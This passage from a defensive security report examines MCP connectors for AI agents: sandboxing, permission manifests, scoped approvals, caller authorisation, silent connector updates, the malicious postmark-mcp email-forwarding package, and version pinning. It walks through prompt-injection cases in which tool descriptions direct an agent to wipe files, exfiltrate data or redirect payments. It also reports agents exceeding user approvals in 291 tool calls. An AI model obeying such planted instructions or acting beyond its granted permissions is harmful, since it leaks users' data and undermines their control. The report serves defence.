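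AgentBox, the program that enforces the manifest, runs each server in its own container, which starts with no access to anything. It then attaches the approved folders, passes in the approved variables and sets firewall rules for the approved addresses. If an agent requests something outside the manifest, AgentBox stops the run. The server's code does not have to change, and the container adds at most about 0.4 seconds to start-up.

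Suppose an agent writes documentation for a software project, using one server for files and another for web pages. The user lets the file server read the code and write to a single README file, and lets the web server contact only one documentation site. An attacker then alters a tool's description to tell the agent to blank every file it reads and send the contents to another website. AgentBox prevents the damage to the code and the theft, but the agent could still blank the README.

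The container has some gaps. AgentBox installs the server's package before it turns on the network rules, so a malicious installation script might contact the internet before the rules apply. It also converts each approved site name into an IP address, which makes any other website at that address reachable too. Precise limits exist only for files, environment variables and network connections, so access to a camera or microphone would be either fully allowed or fully blocked.

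### Manifests generated from code

MCP servers don't come with permission manifests, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator. For each server, one language model reads the code and documentation and drafts five manifests, and a stronger model merges them into one. The researchers ran it on 296 of the most popular servers at about 17 cents per manifest.

The generator listed outgoing connections for 83% of the servers, reading environment variables for 80%, and reading files for 74%. Most servers need the same few permissions, so the general list does little to distinguish a risky server from a safe one. The specific folders and addresses matter more, and the user usually has to choose those.

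To check the manifests, the researchers sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Seventeen developers accepted them as correct, four rejected them, four were still discussing them and 71 did not reply. The study's accuracy figure of 80.9% is 17 out of the 21 developers who accepted or rejected a manifest. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 92%. One developer who rejected a manifest pointed out that the server only called web services and had no need to read files.

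Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generator's choices matched theirs on 787 of 816 decisions (96%), but many of these decisions were easy, since hardly any server needs a camera or Bluetooth. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched exactly. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generator had left out a permission that the researchers included. None of the developers had reported a missing permission, so some may not have checked closely. Leaving out a needed permission is safer than adding an unnecessary one, because it usually makes the server fail rather than giving an attacker more access.

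### Attacks that the container blocked and missed

Bühler and colleagues first tested AgentBox on a server they had written to steal the private key used to log in to other computers. The server could not open the key file. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBox blocked the attacks in eight cases, missed them in five, and blocked only some of the several attacks combined in the last server.

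| Attack | Blocked? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A maps server secretly switches to an attacker's address | Yes | The user approved only the real address |
| A server changes a tool's description after approval so that the agent looks for keys in a system file | Yes | The server cannot open the file |
| A clock server's description instructs the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server | No | Both servers use only what they are allowed to |
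| An attacker sends database commands through a messaging server | No | The server needs the database for its normal work |

The misses occurred because a manifest limits which resources a server can reach, but not how the server or the model uses them. The successes also came under favourable conditions, because the researchers wrote or checked the manifests and one of their testers approved the specific permissions. An ordinary user might approve a whole home folder to save time.

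### Android users and permission requests

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could either accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know that permissions existed, and only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

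Many of the lists were also too long. In a set of 940 apps from the same period, about a third requested permissions they did not use. Their developers often tried to request only what the apps needed, but the documentation was poor. Users therefore saw requests for permissions the apps didn't need, which probably taught them to accept requests they didn't understand.

The warnings helped some people. One in five laboratory participants could describe a time when an app's permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect other users by writing reviews. Android 6.0 and later versions let users grant permissions individually instead of accepting or rejecting the whole list.

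### Narrower choices than "Allow" and "Always Allow"

When a tool needs approval, many agents still offer only two ways to grant it, allowing the call once or allowing every future use of the tool. A user who permanently allows a search tool so that the agent can look through a sales folder has also allowed it to search the rest of the disk.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested an alternative called ConLeash in May. It sits between the host and the server and reduces each call to four properties: where the data comes from (lᵢ), where it goes (lₒ), whether it is sensitive (τ), and what effects the call has (E), such as reading, writing or deleting. An earlier approval, marked with a prime, covers a new call if it covers all four:

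lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′ and lₒ ⊑ lₒ′ and τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊆ E′

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". If the user has approved reading anything in the sales folder, another search of that folder runs without a prompt. A search of the home folder has a broader source, so ConLeash prompts the user again and offers options that differ in scope, such as this file only or everything in its folder.

Users can also write rules that no later approval overrides, for example that the agent must never email files from outside the project. ConLeash tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, so compressing a private file before emailing it does not get around the rule. A language model translates the calls and rules into a formal language, and an ordinary logic program makes the decision.

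Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. In 291 of these calls, the agent went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 (95.5%), Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and "Always Allow" caught none. This comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted. Auto mode is meant to stop dangerous actions, and many of the 291 calls may have been harmless.

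They also ran a study with 16 users. Before it began, 13 said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% under the ordinary interface, but each lasting permission in ConLeash covered only a limited set of calls. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash. These results are encouraging about what people will choose, but they are weaker evidence about whether people notice dangerous requests.

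Speed is a practical obstacle for ConLeash. Its logic program needs 8.2 milliseconds per call, but the language model's translation takes 4.69 seconds unless it has been prepared in advance. ConLeash also cannot yet express time limits or distinguish colleagues' email addresses from strangers'. It assumes that the MCP servers are honest, so it complements a container like AgentBox but can't replace it.

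### Combinations across several servers

Each manifest covers one server, so, like Kirin's check of a single app, it cannot reveal a dangerous combination across several. A defender can combine the manifests and apply the rule for reachable outcomes, but must first translate permissions into labels. AgentBound's permissions are hard to translate. "Outgoing connections" covers both fetching a stranger's web page and uploading a customer list. An email server's manifest would list the same connection to the mail provider and the same environment variable containing a key whether the credential's scopes let the server only read messages or also send and delete them. The manifest helps limit what a server can do to the user's computer, but the inventory still has to cover what the server can do to the user's accounts.

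### Who is making the call

A manifest also doesn't specify who may use the server's permissions. When a user connects an MCP server to Slack, for example, the server may log in once and keep the credential for later calls. If it never checks where those calls come from, another program that can reach the server can read and post messages as the user without stealing a password.

In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the term "caller identity confusion" for a version of Hardy's confused deputy in which an MCP server uses one person's rights to serve somebody else. A phone's operating system checks each app's access to protected resources, but MCP tool calls have no standard record of the person or agent behind them. The server's developer can't rely on a language model to pass that information along either, so many developers ask for authorisation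 once and reuse it.

In March 2026, the researchers reported on 6,137 server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, traces the possible paths from the point where each tool call enters the code to sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file, and looks for an authorisation check on each path. If the code leaves it unclear whether there is a check, the program runs the server and tries the call.

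MCPAuthChecker classed 2,846 projects (46.4%) as insecure because they had no authorisation, reused an old one or checked inconsistently. The share may be higher, since the study lists only 2,554 projects as secure and leaves 737 unclassified. About 53% of the classified projects were insecure. Many popular projects were insecure too, including 43 of the 66 classified projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars.

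These figures describe weaknesses in code, and an attacker also needs a way to reach the server. Many servers run on a laptop and communicate only with the program that started them, which makes this attack much harder. In tests, MCPAuthChecker detected 92.3% of authorisation in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript, so it may have classed some secure projects as insecure. But in a separate check of 87 popular projects, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server's machine.

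A server's developer can fix the problem by tying each authorisation to one caller and checking it on every call. Until then, an owner can run a separate copy of the server for each agent and block network access to each copy. The inventory should record which other programs and people can reach each server, because the agent's own list of tools does not include them.

### How quickly approved connectors change

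Even a correct manifest or inventory describes a connector only as it was on the day someone checked it. Researchers have paid little attention to what happens afterwards. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and classed only two as about operations, although they name silent policy changes as one of the failures that let vulnerabilities persist.

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors that were already available in the two assistants, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of these, 931 (37%) changed. They gained 1,686 tools, and their developers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and changed the inputs of 664 tools. Dropbox's connector, for example, changed in several ways at once. Users rarely received a notice or a new request for consent.

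| Dropbox connector | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds instructions to the model's context | No | Yes |

The last row reflects a new ChatGPT feature that lets a connector give the model general instructions in addition to its tool descriptions. By the end of June, 283 connectors were using it. Most used it to help the model choose the right tool, but the instructions can affect other work too. One connector, Aleph, instructs the agent to send feedback whenever a tool gives a poor result, and PromptArmor notes that the feedback could include sensitive data.

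The "nine minutes" in the title is an average across all the connectors. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes. Most of the changes were probably ordinary product development. In the most worrying kind, 21 connectors, fewer than 1% of the total, went from read-only to having tools that create, edit or delete content.

Still, an organisation with several connectors should expect frequent changes. If each connector has a 37% chance of changing within six weeks, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five changes is:

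1 − (1 − 0.37)⁵ ≈ 90%

An annual review would therefore miss many changes for months.

### Silent changes in the MCP registry

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the official MCP registry as it stood in August. Of its 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Between versions, 51.1% of those servers changed their description, their software packages or the address of their remote service. 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the listed names and identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

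Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, and many of these could be harmless corrections. More importantly, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote service to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine, but neither the registry nor a user's client can distinguish a company changing its hosting provider from an attacker taking over the name.

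The registry does not record tool definitions, so a developer can add a tool that deletes files and leave no trace in the registry's history unless something else changes too. The 51.1% therefore covers only changes to the outer listing, and the share of servers whose tools or behaviour changed is unknown.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding, perhaps because careless developers tend to cause both problems. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and confirmed 165, a precision of 56%. Precision ranged from 17% for command injection to 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version. The scanner's errors don't affect the counts of changed servers, which come from comparing registry records directly.

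The same scan found no server with obvious hidden instructions in its tool descriptions, which suggests that openly malicious descriptions are rare in the registry, though the scan could have missed disguised ones. An update can still be malicious when the tool's description is not openly malicious.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, had published the code for an MCP server on GitHub but had not released it on the software registry npm. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer called phanpak uploaded a copy to npm under the name postmark-mcp on September 15, 2025. The developer had a real name, a public profile and 31 other packages.

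The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, had one extra line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to a domain that appeared to belong to the developer. Recipients could not see the extra address. The agent would have had no sign of it either, since the tool reported success.

The security company Koi discovered the change when its monitoring software flagged the new version. Its researchers contacted the developer, who did not answer but soon deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed could continue to forward mail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that Koi published its findings on September 25. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, published its entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the next day.

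Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and its service was unaffected. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but called this a guess. It assumed 1,500 downloads a week, with a fifth in active use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. This tool turned malicious two days after it first appeared, though Koi also warned of tools that earn users' trust for months before doing so.

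Most of the checks in an inventory would have missed the change. The tool could already send email to anyone, so its labels stayed the same. A manifest like AgentBound's would also have stayed the same, because the server sent the stolen copies through the email service the tool was supposed to use. A policy that restricted the recipients in the agent's request would not have helped, because the server added the extra recipient afterwards.

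### Pinning and comparing versions

An owner can prevent surprise updates by pinning a connector, which means recording the approved version and refusing any other until somebody has reviewed it. The record should include a hash of the package, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If even one character changes, the hash no longer matches.

Pinning would have protected someone who had approved version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp, but not someone who first installed version 1.0.16, because the pin would have kept the malicious line in place. That user needed to check the publisher, which was not Postmark. Pinning also delays security fixes, so an owner who pins a connector has to review its updates regularly.

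The owner can't pin a package for a remote connector, because the company that runs the connector can change its code at any time. The client can still save the connector's web address, tool definitions, scopes and instructions, then hold back any that change. Kraishan recommends that clients alert users when the address changes, and that the registry keep a history of tool definitions and require fresh consent when a service moves to a new host. The client should compare the tools every time it retrieves the list, because a check at the start of each session could miss a later change. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool whose description turns malicious after the third call.

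### Rerunning the derivation

A person who had to approve every change would soon face the kind of prompts that Android users ignored. Rerunning the derivation helps identify the changes that matter. The owner compares the reachable outcomes before and after the update, as when adding a connector.

Suppose the office assistant has only its file reader, its database tool and a read-only connector for cloud storage. It can read untrusted content and private data, but none of the four outcomes is reachable. The storage company then adds a tool that uploads files and shares them with any email address. The new tool sends data out, changes state and stores text that the assistant may read later, so theft, sabotage and planted instructions become reachable. The owner hasn't installed anything, but this update needs the same scrutiny as a new connector.

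Changes that open no new outcome can still matter. Dropbox's connector could already write when PromptArmor's study began, so its four destructive tools would not have added a label. The owner would notice them only by comparing individual rows, including the note on whether each action is reversible.

| What changed | What the owner should do |
|---|---|
| A tool, scope or setting | Relabel the affected rows, then recalculate the outcomes and routes |
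| A description or instruction | Read the new text for anything that affects other tools or sends data somewhere new |
| The publisher or web address | Hold the update until someone confirms who is behind it |
| The code, with the same tools | Compare the code and repeat any analysis of its effects |
| Nothing visible, on a remote connector | Repeat the tests of its behaviour from time to time |

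Much of this can run automatically, including the label check and ACaM's code analysis. But either could miss a line like the one in postmark-mcp, because an email tool sends data to outside addresses both before and after the change. A plain comparison of the two versions would have shown one new line containing a fixed email address. For connectors that handle mail, money or passwords, it is worth having a person read that comparison before the new version runs.
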